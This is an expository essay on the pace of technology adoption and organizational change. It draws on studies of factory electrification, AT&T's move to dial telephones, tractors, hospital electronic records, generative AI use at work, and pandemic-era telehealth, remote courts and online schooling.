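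Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. These figures include motors that turned the old shafts, so they measure the use of motors rather than changes in factory practice. Nobody counted how many factories had unit drive. Devine infers from textbooks, engineers' debates and the design of machine tools that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War.

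Manufacturing productivity began to grow faster at about the same time. Output per hour grew 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterwards. In the 1920s alone, output rose 64 percent while hours worked fell 5 percent, and output per unit of capital rose by half after falling for forty years. David calculated that the growth of electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration, but this is a correlation, and factories also adopted assembly lines in those years. Factory electrification is still the best-known example of what economists now call the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips while firms invest in complements and rises later.

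Much of the delay was reasonable for factory owners. Few would scrap a steam plant that still worked, so unit drive spread mainly through new factories. By 1904 the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30 percent of their products to individual motors. Factories also had to wait for power companies to supply cheap electricity. They bought the electricity for 36 percent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 percent in 1919. From 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering for free, in effect paying for the customer's co-invention. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to say whether group or unit drive was better without knowing all of a factory's operating conditions.

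### Telephone operators at AT&T

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied AT&T, a company that should have been able to automate quickly. It had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had studied automatic switching for years. Almon Strowger had invented the first automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service covered 32 percent of its system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the company converted its last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

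For its first thirty years, automatic telephone equipment was often not worth using. AT&T tested it in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved on the operators' service. Engineers took about another decade to match the operators' speed and accuracy.

By then the whole business depended on operators. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and accounts around them. In large cities, for example, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. Callers could not enter a name on a dial, so the company printed letters beside the numbers. It also had to persuade its local managers, get regulators to approve new prices, and use newspapers, radio and demonstrations to teach the public to dial.

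Feigenbaum and Gross put this problem into a simple model. A company carries out several activities, and each one combines its own task with a task common to all of them, as call switching was. Leaving out the cost of buying the machines, the cost of activity i is

g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β·[γ₀ = γᵢ]

Here γ₀ is 1 if the company has automated the common task and 0 if not, and γᵢ is the same for the activity's own task. The company saves α by automating both. It gains β when it does both tasks the same way, by hand or by machine. The bracket is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

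Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. Doing everything by hand costs 0.85. Automating only the common task raises the cost to 0.90, because the machine doesn't fit the rest of the work. Automating everything lowers it to 0.65, but the company must then pay to change every task at once. If a better machine raises α to 0.4, automating only the common task costs 0.80, which is less than doing everything by hand even though the machine still fits badly. In general, automating only the common task lowers running costs when ½α is greater than β. People who expect AI to spread faster than earlier tools are in effect predicting a large α, and people who expect organizations to set the pace are predicting a large β. Nobody has measured β for a school or a hospital.

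Feigenbaum and Gross studied what changed when cities switched to dial telephones by matching conversion dates from newspapers to census records of telephone workers from 1910 to 1940. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after conversion, and the industry's local workforce fell by 30 percent. The number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers rose, so conversion involved more than replacing operators with machines.

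The remaining sixty years had more to do with the size of towns than with the company's organization. A network of Q telephones has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which passes a billion at about 45,000 telephones, so operators' work became much harder as cities grew. By 1940, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities in the data had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of the next fifty, 31 percent of cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the rest. Small exchanges gained much less from mechanical switching, and AT&T had thousands of them.

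This account doesn't fit well with independent companies' early installation of Strowger's switches in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to provide an operator around the clock. Small exchanges could evidently benefit from the switches, so AT&T's own equipment or preferences may have added to the delay there.

Regulation probably did not cause the delay. Regulators capped AT&T's profit as a percentage of its capital, which if anything encouraged the company to buy machines. The state-run telephone systems in Britain and Australia also changed slowly. Both countries opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain did not close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia until 1991. None of the three systems had much competition, so the comparison does not show whether competition would have sped up the change.

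### Tractors without any obstacles

Tractors also spread slowly. Under 4 percent of American farms had one in 1920, about 23 percent in 1940 and nearly half in 1950. Historians and economists have blamed small farms, scarce credit and farmers' unfamiliarity with engines. The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), argued that the pace can be explained without these obstacles.

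Manuelli and Seshadri built a model of American agriculture from 1910 to 1960 in which farmers choose between horses and tractors. These farmers know all the prices, can borrow freely and need no time to learn. Manuelli and Seshadri gave the model the actual history of farm wages and tractor prices, and adjusted the tractor prices for quality by estimating how much buyers paid for features such as extra horsepower. The farmers in the model switched to tractors about as slowly as the real ones had.

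Tractors spread slowly partly because early models were heavy and useful mainly for plowing and for driving other machines by belt. From the mid-1920s farmers could buy models that worked between rows of growing corn, and in the 1930s manufacturers replaced steel wheels with rubber tires. Wages mattered more. Horses need more human labor than tractors do, so they stayed economical while farm labor was cheap. If a tractor costs $300 a year more than horses and saves 800 hours of work, for example, it saves money only when wages are above 37.5 cents an hour. Farm wages were low through the 1930s and rose steeply during and after the Second World War, when farmers bought tractors in large numbers.

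This seriously challenges every explanation based on organizations, but obstacles may have existed even though the model fits without them. The historian Sally Clarke, in *Regulation and the Revolution in United States Farm Productivity* (1994), found that many Corn Belt farms large enough to profit from a tractor in the late 1920s did not have one. Farmers bought more tractors after New Deal programs steadied crop prices and made credit easier to get. They may have faced both unfavorable prices and a shortage of credit.

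Classroom television looks like the early tractor. It saved no labor, so a school would have had little reason to buy it even with a perfectly flexible timetable. Farmers also kept the wages that a tractor saved, whereas teachers and principals rarely keep the savings from a new tool.

The tractor comparison gives some reason to expect organizations to adopt AI sooner. A farmer who bought a poor tractor in 1920 had to keep using it, so it made sense to wait for a better one. A firm that pays for AI by the month can switch to a better model when it appears. It risks only the effort of reorganizing its work around a tool that may soon be out of date.

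### Were the three institutions slower?

Farmers could also adopt new technology quickly. The economist Zvi Griliches showed in 1957 that Iowa's farmers increased the share of their corn acreage planted with hybrid seed from about 10 percent to about 90 percent in four years. Hybrid seed raised yields, and farmers could plant it with the same equipment in the same fields. Feigenbaum and Gross add that doctors quickly took up vaccines and antibiotics in the mid-twentieth century, also without much change in how they practiced. Doctors took some forty years, however, to go from the first computer records to using them in most hospitals.

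The logistic curve gives a rough way to compare speeds. The times below assume that adoption eventually reaches everyone:

| Technology | What is counted | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | Share of corn acreage | About 4 |
| Desktop computers in American schools | Schools with any computer | About 8 |
| Computerized clinical data and doctors' order entry in American hospitals | Hospitals with the system | 15 to 17 |
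| Electric motors in American factories | Share of power for machinery | About 30 |
| Automatic switching at AT&T | Share of the system with dial service | About 38 |
| Tractors on American farms | Farms with a tractor | About 40 |

Schools and hospitals do not look unusually slow at acquiring equipment. The comparison favors them somewhat, because a school counts as an adopter once it has one computer, while a factory owner had to replace many motors to raise the electric share. Computers also arrived later, when incomes were higher. Still, these cases do not suggest that profit-seeking owners always adopt faster. Federal courts were nearly as quick as the Iowa farmers, reaching almost universal electronic filing about five years after they began installing it nationally.

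The sectors differed more in how they changed after adopting the technology. Manufacturers eventually rebuilt their factories around the motor, AT&T eliminated most of its operators' work, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from roughly 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Schools bought computers within a decade but kept the class, the timetable and the single teacher.

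Some of this difference comes from which technologies historians study. Motors, tractors and automatic switches are famous because they were widely adopted. Film and radio may have been poor tools for teaching, and factories have also abandoned plenty of poor tools that nobody now writes about. A fair test would compare how schools and businesses treated inventions that were equally useful to both, but nobody has assembled a list of such inventions.

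### How long technologies take to reach a country

With larger datasets, researchers need not rely on a few well-known cases. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) uses data on 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. For most of these technologies, nobody knows what share of possible users had adopted them, so the data give amounts instead, such as the number of telephones or the tons of freight that trains carried.

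Comin and Hobijn therefore inferred the delay from the shape of each country's curve. In their model, improved versions of a technology arrive every year, but a country can use each one only after a delay of D years. Use of a new technology grows fast at first and then more slowly. A country with a longer delay follows the same path later, so in any given year its curve is steeper and bends more. A country that is only poorer has a lower curve of the same shape, so the researchers can distinguish a late start from low use.

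On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to well under twenty years for personal computers and the internet. It was roughly four years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. By this measure, AI should spread faster than electricity did, even if it were no more useful.

The delay in adoption may have shortened partly because of when the data stop. Data ending in the early 2000s cannot show a 45-year delay for a technology invented in 1975. They would leave out countries that had not yet adopted it, as well as recent inventions that were going to spread slowly. The average also includes many poor countries, so it cannot be used to forecast adoption in American hospitals.

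Comin and Martí Mestieri then studied 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They measured access by how long a technology took to reach a country, and use by how intensively the country then used it. Over two centuries, the gap in access between rich and poor countries narrowed while the gap in use widened. A poor country now gets a new technology almost as soon as a rich one but may use far less of it for its size and income. The two economists did not measure changed practice, since a count of telephones does not show what a business does with them.

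Curves of this kind do not show why adoption was slow, because different causes can produce the same shape. Adoption follows an S-shape if people learn about a tool from one another. It can also do so if everyone already knows about the tool but more people buy it as the price falls, or if owners replace old equipment only when it wears out. Scarce credit and low wages, for example, would each lead to slow early sales of tractors. To tell such causes apart, researchers need places or groups in which one cause changed and the others did not.

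### Generative AI beside the computer and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares how quickly Americans adopted generative AI and the computer. In 1984 the US government's monthly labor survey began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. In August and November 2024 the three economists asked more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI in almost the same words. They measured adoption from the first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC of 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022, and they chose those dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

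An early version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their job after two years, about the same as the 25 percent who used computers after three. Outside work, the figures were 34 percent for AI and 5 percent for computers, probably because of the difference in cost. The published version raised the estimates for late 2024 and concluded that AI had spread faster than the computer at work too. It estimated that people used AI in 1 to 7 percent of work hours.

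The share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). Computer use at work took five years to make a similar gain, from 25 percent in 1984 to 37 percent in 1989. Gallup also finds growth in AI use, toward 50 percent, but a survey by Hartley and colleagues found a fall, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

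The result depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang instead count from the first usable product, which for computers means the Apple II and its rivals in 1977 and for AI means GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. By this count, AI took seven years to reach 45 percent of workers and the computer took sixteen, but the internet reached 42 percent about as quickly as AI. AI therefore spread faster at work than the computer from either starting date, but faster than the internet only if the count starts with ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the better starting point for ordinary users because few people outside programming could have used GPT-2, though it leaves out the years in which developers were already preparing products.

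AI arrived after the computer and the internet, so people can use it on equipment they already have, by typing or speaking (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). Farm households, by contrast, got electricity more than thirty years after cities did. Appel and colleagues suggest, from the way businesses used Anthropic's models, that companies may still need to collect and organize their internal information before AI can do complex work for them. Those data come from paying customers, so they cannot show what kept other firms away.

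Counts of firms give very different results from counts of workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, reports that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, when about 41 percent of workers were using it. TechInformed reports that executives' answers in another survey implied that 78 percent of the labor force worked at a firm that had adopted it. These figures can all be roughly right, because most firms are tiny, so a small share of firms can employ most workers, and many workers use AI without their employer's involvement. The wording of the question also affects the result. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites a finding that 7 percent of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services and 17 percent said they used it in any business function.

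Each figure measures a different stage:

| Measure for the United States | Latest figure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Labor force at firms that have adopted AI, by executives' account | 78 percent, late 2025 | Close to access |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 24 percent, October 2026 | Use somewhere in the firm |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | 45 percent, spring 2026 | Use, however light |
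| Users of generative AI who use it every day | About a quarter, 2026 | Heavy use |

None of these figures measures changes in practice. The closest evidence comes from Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026). In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, they showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that worker's occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and which of those involved generative AI. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, the share of workers using AI exceeded 20 percent in four out of five occupations but exceeded 70 percent in only one out of six. It did not exceed 70 percent for any task. The economists call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

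A worker who uses AI for a task may still do the job in the same order, with the same colleagues and for the same purpose, much as a mill kept working the same way after it put a motor on its old shaft. But this shallow use may not last. People who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks, and people whose main tasks suited AI were more likely to use it for their other work. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes some effort at first, but each further use takes little.

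Workers who do nearly the same job differ widely in whether they use AI, which suggests that use depends on more than how useful AI is for a task. Office and administrative workers use it less than predicted from their tasks, and people with a lot of freedom in their jobs use it more. Bick and colleagues think that privacy and compliance rules and weaker technical skills may hold office workers back. The survey does not show whether an office worker who does not use AI lacks permission, training or interest.

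## Subsidies, laws and emergencies as natural experiments

In a natural experiment, a law, subsidy or accident affects some organizations but not similar ones, for reasons that have little to do with the organizations. Economists can then compare the two groups almost as if they had been assigned at random. Several natural experiments have taken place among American hospitals, because Congress subsidized only some of them and states passed different laws about medical records. The coronavirus pandemic was a cruder experiment because it hit schools, hospitals and courts in the same month and left hardly any unaffected group for comparison.

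### Paying hospitals to adopt records

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH) in February 2009. Short-stay general hospitals could collect federal payments if they installed electronic health records and met requirements called "meaningful use", such as recording certain patient data. From 2015, Medicare also cut its payments to hospitals that fell short. Psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-stay hospitals were not eligible. Julia Adler-Milstein, a researcher on health information, explained in Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* that Congress had a fixed amount of money and had to choose which hospitals to fund.

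Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used this dividing line in a 2017 paper in *Health Affairs*. They followed 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). The table shows the average yearly increase, in percentage points, in the share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic record.

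| | 2008–2010 | 2011–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 7.8 |

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It uses the ineligible hospitals to estimate what would have happened without the law, as software improved and prices fell. Subtracting their change from that of the eligible hospitals puts the law's effect at 7.8 points a year. Adler-Milstein and Jha's own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 7.9, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation (2017). Over five years, the effect adds up to about 39 points, more than half of the eligible hospitals' total gain.

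The method assumes that without the subsidy adoption would have sped up equally in both groups. This is doubtful, because the eligible hospitals had reached the part of the S-shaped curve where adoption speeds up anyway, while the others had barely started. Figures in *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* allow a rough check. They put adoption at 9.4 percent in 2008 and 83.8 percent in 2015. Gaining 3.2 points a year would have brought hospitals to 15.8 percent in 2010, which implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.30 a year. At that rate, about 45 percent would have had a basic record by 2015, 39 points below the real figure. The comparison with ineligible hospitals gives the same gap. The match is partly luck, but two quite different methods both show a large effect. From 2010 to 2015 the actual growth rate was about 0.66 a year, fast enough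 to go from 10 to 90 percent in under seven years.

By 2015 the government had paid out about $21 billion, or just under $5 million for each eligible hospital in the study, which covered a good part of the typical cost of installing a system. For-profit hospitals responded especially strongly. Adler-Milstein thought this showed that hospitals had not bought records systems earlier because doing so was not profitable.

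These results weaken the case that organizational inertia explains hospitals' slow adoption of electronic records in the forty years before HITECH. Even a basic record included doctors' notes, nurses' assessments and drug orders, so some staff had to change their routines. Hospitals that had put off this change for decades made it within five years once they were paid to and faced a penalty if they didn't. Changing routines was expensive, which is the β in the AT&T model, but possible. The subsidy doesn't show how much of that expense was software and how much was retraining and redesign, because hospitals could spend the money on either.

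The study also leaves out how hospitals used the records. It counted a hospital as an adopter if even one ward was computerized. When the paper appeared, Jha wrote on Twitter that the hard part would be using the records to improve care (Fierce Healthcare, 2017). More than 95 percent of American hospitals now have electronic records, but the program's checks on how well the systems worked after installation "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*.

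Some critics considered the HITECH program an exercise in ticking boxes, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services*. It rewarded hospitals for following required processes, with little attention to how clinicians worked or whether patients did better, and it did little to get hospitals to exchange data. Research reviewed in *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* found that meeting the requirements had no effect on spending per patient or on hospitals' margins, although the evidence that electronic records make care safer is stronger. HITECH quickly expanded access to electronic records and substantially increased their use, but it changed practice much less than its supporters had hoped.

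Hospitals kept their electronic records after the subsidies ended. This is only modest evidence that the records are valuable, because going back to paper is expensive and Medicare still penalizes hospitals that don't use them.

### Laws that made records costlier to keep

California's ban on sound recording stopped courts from using equipment they already had. Most regulation works less directly, by making a tool more expensive or less useful, so researchers can see its effect only by comparing many organizations. The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker made two such comparisons for hospital records, using data from the years before HITECH.

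By 2002 about half the states had laws restricting hospitals from disclosing patients' information without their permission. These laws could encourage hospitals to adopt electronic records by reassuring patients, or discourage them by making records harder to share with other hospitals. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2008) estimated that the laws reduced adoption by 24 percent.

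A simple comparison of states did not show that privacy laws slowed adoption. Hospitals in states with these laws were, if anything, slightly more likely to have electronic records. But these states were also richer and larger, and rich states may want both privacy laws and modern hospitals. Miller and Tucker therefore looked for an instrument, which is economists' term for something that influenced a state's privacy laws but had no other connection to its hospitals' computers. They chose two: the share of residents who had signed up to the national "Do Not Call" list, which blocks telephone salespeople, and the state's resistance to a federal identity-card law. They predicted each state's privacy law from these measures of its residents' apparent taste for privacy, and found that hospitals in states with a predicted law were less likely to adopt electronic records.

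The size of this estimate depends on the instruments, and in the 2008 draft it was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard. Two other results make it more credible. The same method showed no clear effect on intensive care monitoring systems, which collect data that hospitals rarely share. The version published in 2009 also followed states over time. According to the University of Virginia (2009), adoption rose 21 percent in states that dropped their extra privacy rules and 11 percent in states that kept them. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because legislators may have dropped the rules when hospitals were already planning to buy. But it also suggests that the rules slowed adoption, and it doesn't depend on the instruments.

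Miller and Tucker also found that the privacy laws probably slowed adoption by restricting disclosure, which removed part of the benefit of electronic records. Where no privacy law applied, one hospital's adoption of electronic records made a neighboring hospital about 7 percent more likely to adopt, presumably because the two could then exchange records. Where a privacy law applied, the neighbor's choice made no detectable difference. Hospitals in those states also cared less about whether their software was compatible with that of neighboring hospitals.

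Miller and Tucker's other study, *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (2011), is a cleaner natural experiment because the law it examines had little to do with hospitals. When a patient sues a hospital, each side must hand over relevant documents before the trial if the other asks for them. From the late 1990s, and mostly in 2006 and 2007, states wrote rules that extended this duty to electronic files. Miller and Tucker trace the rules mainly to lawsuits against banks, such as one in which the Swiss bank UBS had to pay $29.2 million, partly because it had not kept its data properly.

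The rules made electronic records riskier for hospitals to own, because these records contain time stamps that paper lacks. In one case, a patient left paralyzed after surgery sued over the surgeon's competence. The time stamps suggested that the anesthesiologist might not have been in the room for the whole operation, and the lawsuit's focus shifted to the anesthesiologist. In another, a radiologist opened a patient's file before testifying, and the system marked the file as modified that day.

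Among 3,712 hospitals between 1994 and 2007, about 3.3 percent of those without electronic records adopted them in a given year. In states with the new rules, this rate fell by about 1.1 percentage points, or a third. If both rates held for ten years, 28 percent of these hospitals would adopt electronic records without the rules and 20 percent with them. Smaller hospitals reacted most, probably because preparing for a lawsuit costs about the same for a hospital of any size. The effect disappeared in tests that used false dates for the rules or software that leaves no trail useful in court. The estimate's main weakness is that ten of the thirteen states acted in 2006 or 2007, so it relies heavily on one or two years of decisions, and some hospitals may only have been waiting to see how courts would apply the rules.

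The two studies show that a rule can slow a technology considerably without mentioning it, and that hospital managers respond to legal risk. They do not show that privacy or evidence rules are bad policy, since an injured patient may need those time stamps. The rules cut adoption by between a quarter and a third, a smaller effect than that of HITECH funding, which more than doubled the growth rate of electronic records.

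Some evidence suggests that regulation can sometimes help a technology spread. Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, studied health information exchanges, organizations that let separate hospitals and doctors share patients' records. Some states paid for exchanges, some restricted them to protect privacy, and some did both. A privacy law without money reduced the number of exchanges, which agrees with Miller and Tucker, but money without a privacy law had no measurable effect. Only states that both offered money and required patients' consent saw a net increase. In those states, the likelihood that a local health care market had a working exchange rose by 11 percent, according to Simmons (2016), in *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care*.

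Exchanges in those states also reported fewer problems with patients' privacy concerns, so the consent rules may have helped by settling who could see a record. But states that passed both kinds of law may have been more serious about exchanges to begin with, and few exchanges were running in the years the data cover, 2004 to 2009. Still, the two studies are reasonably consistent. Miller and Tucker measured laws that restricted sharing and gave hospitals nothing in return, and Adjerid and colleagues show that the outcome depends on what comes with the restriction.

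### The pandemic and medicine

In March 2020 governments closed schools, courts stopped admitting the public and patients stayed away from clinics. All three institutions moved to telephone and video within weeks. The table compares their use of remote methods before March 2020, at the peak and at the latest date available, though the figures do not always measure the same thing.

| | Before | Peak | Latest |
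|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare visits by video or telephone | 0.1 percent of primary care visits, February 2020 | 44 percent of primary care visits, April 2020 | About 5 percent of outpatient visits, 2025 |
| Medicare patients who used telehealth during the year | 0.3 percent, 2016 | 48 percent, 2020 | 23 percent, 2025 |
| State court hearings by video | None in Michigan, April and May 2019 | More than 35,000 in Michigan, April and May 2020 | No national count; about 150,000 remote civil hearings a month in California, 2023 |
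| Online schooling | Under 1 percent of public school pupils in full-time virtual schools | 77 percent of public schools moved some or all classes online, spring 2020 | A little over 1 percent of pupils in virtual schools, early 2020s |

Medicine has the best data. Until March 2020, Medicare limited telehealth largely to rural areas, and patients typically had to travel to an approved clinic for the video visit, according to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth*. The government then waived these conditions so that patients could take part from home, and paid for some visits by ordinary telephone. Telehealth visits for primary care rose from about 14,000 a week to 1.3 million in April, according to the American Hospital Association (2020).

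The rule change alone doesn't explain the jump, because the new rules were national but the response varied by city. In April 2020, the share of primary care visits held remotely ranged from a third in Phoenix to nearly two thirds in Boston. ASPE (2020), the federal health department's research office, noted that cities with many coronavirus patients tended to use telehealth more, but so did San Francisco, which had largely escaped the first wave. It concluded that fear of infection and the readiness of patients and doctors both mattered.

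The rules stayed loose after the fear of infection had passed, so the effects of the two can be roughly separated. The share of patients using telehealth fell from 48 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in 2021, 25 percent in 2023 and 23 percent in 2025, according to the *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Measured by visits, telehealth peaked at over 40 percent of outpatient care and settled at about 5 percent, according to *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). That is some fifty times the level under the old payment rule, but only about an eighth of the peak, when the alternative was risking infection. The old rule had clearly held back some telehealth that people wanted, but much less than the April figure suggested. Some of the lasting use is also due to the emergency, because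 doctors bought equipment and patients learned to use it when they had little choice.

Five years later, Congress unintentionally created the reverse experiment by letting the looser rules lapse. The rules were temporary, and lawmakers had renewed them repeatedly, for as little as three months at a time. They expired on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown. In the first 17 days of October, the share of visits held by telehealth fell 24 percent among patients in traditional Medicare and 13 percent among those in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that can set their own telehealth benefits. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the drop to doctors' uncertainty about being paid later. The American Telemedicine Association estimated that about 30 percent of hospitals and health systems stopped offering Medicare telehealth, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems pause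 Medicare telehealth visits during government shutdown*.

Visits also fell among private-plan patients, though the lapsed rule did not bind their plans, perhaps because clinics did not want to run two systems or did not know which patients the lapse covered. Most visits continued during the lapse, at least for a few weeks, presumably because doctors expected Congress to pay them eventually. A law of November 12 restored the rules with back pay, and the current extension runs to the end of 2027, the American College of Physicians reports.

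Telehealth lasted best in mental health care. Nearly half of Medicare patients' mental health visits were remote in 2021 to 2023, according to Health Capital Consultants' *Telehealth Utilization Stabilizes as Legislative Uncertainty Persists*. Psychiatry suits remote visits because it consists mostly of talking and listening, as the Nebraska doctors had found in the 1960s. Congress also made Medicare's coverage of remote mental health care permanent, so clinics could invest in it with more confidence than in other remote services. Despite the wider decline in telehealth, the share of privately insured patients with a telehealth claim rose from 17.3 percent in late 2025 to 18.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US telehealth utilization climbs 10.1% in Q1, led by mental health visits*.

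### The pandemic and the courts

Courts had used their power over their own rules to keep cameras out, but in March 2020 the same power let them move quickly. State supreme courts issued emergency orders that month allowing hearings by video, and the Texas court administration gave judges Zoom accounts. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2021 that Texas courts, which had never held a civil hearing by video, held 1.1 million remote proceedings between March 2020 and February 2021. In August 2020 a Texas court held a jury trial over Zoom in a criminal speeding case.

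Few similar trials followed. Jury trials went back to the courtroom, where lawyers prefer to hold them and a defendant has a constitutional right to confront witnesses. Many states kept routine hearings remote, including scheduling conferences, minor traffic matters and uncontested motions. A lawyer who used to drive an hour and wait another for a five-minute hearing now attends from a desk. As with electronic filing, the lawyers and the parties keep most of the savings and nobody's job changes much.

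Permission for remote hearings has often been temporary, like Medicare's permission for remote care. California's legislature authorized remote hearings in civil cases for a limited period, and in 2023 it extended that period instead of making the change permanent. The statute requires a court reporter at a remote trial to be in the courtroom. Federal courts kept less remote access than California's did. Their authority under an emergency law to hold many criminal hearings by video, if the defendant agreed, expired in May 2023. The Judicial Conference also ended its emergency permission for the public to listen to civil proceedings by telephone, though it let judges continue live audio for civil hearings without witnesses. The Supreme Court first broadcast an argument live in May 2020. It kept live audio after the justices returned to the courtroom but still allows no cameras.

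### The pandemic and the schools

When the pandemic forced schools to close, most tried to teach over the internet. Congress gave them about $190 billion in emergency aid over the following year, and they spent part of it on computers. In *Education Week* surveys, 42 percent of educators said their elementary pupils had a device each before the pandemic, and 84 percent said they did by March 2021. This increase in devices took a year and might otherwise have taken most of a decade.

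Schools kept the devices but almost completely stopped teaching remotely. By early 2022 nearly every public school offered full-time teaching in person. Enrollment in full-time virtual schools roughly doubled, but from a very low level. No law forced most schools to reopen their classrooms, and they had the equipment and recent experience to continue online. But parents, pupils and teachers mostly wanted to go back. Parents needed somewhere for their children to be during working hours, and pupils were learning less at home.

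Many schools kept their ordinary structure online. A secondary pupil might log in to one teacher's class at nine and another's at ten, using the usual textbooks. Schools that wanted to redesign teaching for the screen had only a few weeks, so the episode does not show what a school built for remote teaching could achieve.

### Speed, and the cost in quality

Hospitals needed about seven years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption of electronic records at the pace HITECH set. In the spring of 2020, remote visits, hearings and lessons went from rare to routine in about a month. The law changed within days, governments paid, and nobody could insist on meeting in person because in-person services were closed. The technology was also ready, since people already owned telephones and computers with cameras, and hospitals had already installed the electronic records that doctors needed to see from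 home. None of this was true of the television links of the 1970s, so an emergency in 1974 could not have produced the same result.

The change that took a month during the pandemic was mostly a change of place. A doctor still saw one patient at a time, a judge still heard one case, and a teacher still taught one class. Electronic records took longer, despite $21 billion in funding, because they changed what doctors and nurses did all day. The pandemic is therefore good evidence of how fast these institutions can adopt a tool that runs on existing equipment and leaves their roles unchanged, but weak evidence of how fast they can reorganize. It is also a misleading guide to long-term use, since most remote work had ended within two or three years.

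Researchers then measured the harm done by this haste, which was greatest in schools. Engzell and colleagues (2021) studied about 350,000 Dutch primary school pupils, who happened to take national tests just before and just after an eight-week closure. Compared with earlier years, pupils lost about three percentile points, or roughly a fifth of a year's progress. They would normally have learned that much in the weeks the schools were shut, so on average they learned little or nothing at home. The losses were up to 60 percent larger among children whose parents had little education. The Netherlands had a short closure and some of the best home internet connections in the world, so missing equipment is a poor explanation for the losses.

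In the United States, districts reopened at different times, which allows another comparison, between in-person and remote teaching. Rebecca Jack and colleagues found that pass rates on state mathematics tests in 11 states fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points between 2019 and 2021. Comparing districts in the same local area, they estimated that the fall was 13.4 points smaller in a fully in-person district than in a fully remote one. Districts that stayed closed may have differed in other ways, such as how badly the virus hit them, and comparing neighbors removes only part of this problem. Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues used data on 2.1 million pupils and found that remote teaching also widened the gap in mathematics between rich and poor schools. The gap did not grow where schools stayed open.

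Telehealth had better results. Carter Nakamoto and colleagues (2024) compared Medicare patients of health systems that used a lot of telehealth in 2021 and 2022 with patients of systems that used little. Patients of the high-telehealth systems had 2.2 percent more visits, and their care cost 1.6 percent more. They also went to emergency rooms 2.7 percent less often and were more likely to keep taking their diabetes and cholesterol drugs. Telehealth did add visits, as insurers had long feared, but the increase was small and patients appear to have benefited.

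Evidence from the courts is thinner. A National Center for State Courts study of judges' time in Texas found that remote hearings took about a third longer than hearings in person, mainly because of technical problems and unprepared participants. But Pew reported that default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued doesn't appear, fell by 8 percent in Arizona's civil courts in June 2020 compared with a year earlier. That may mean more people took part, though the pandemic also changed who was being sued.

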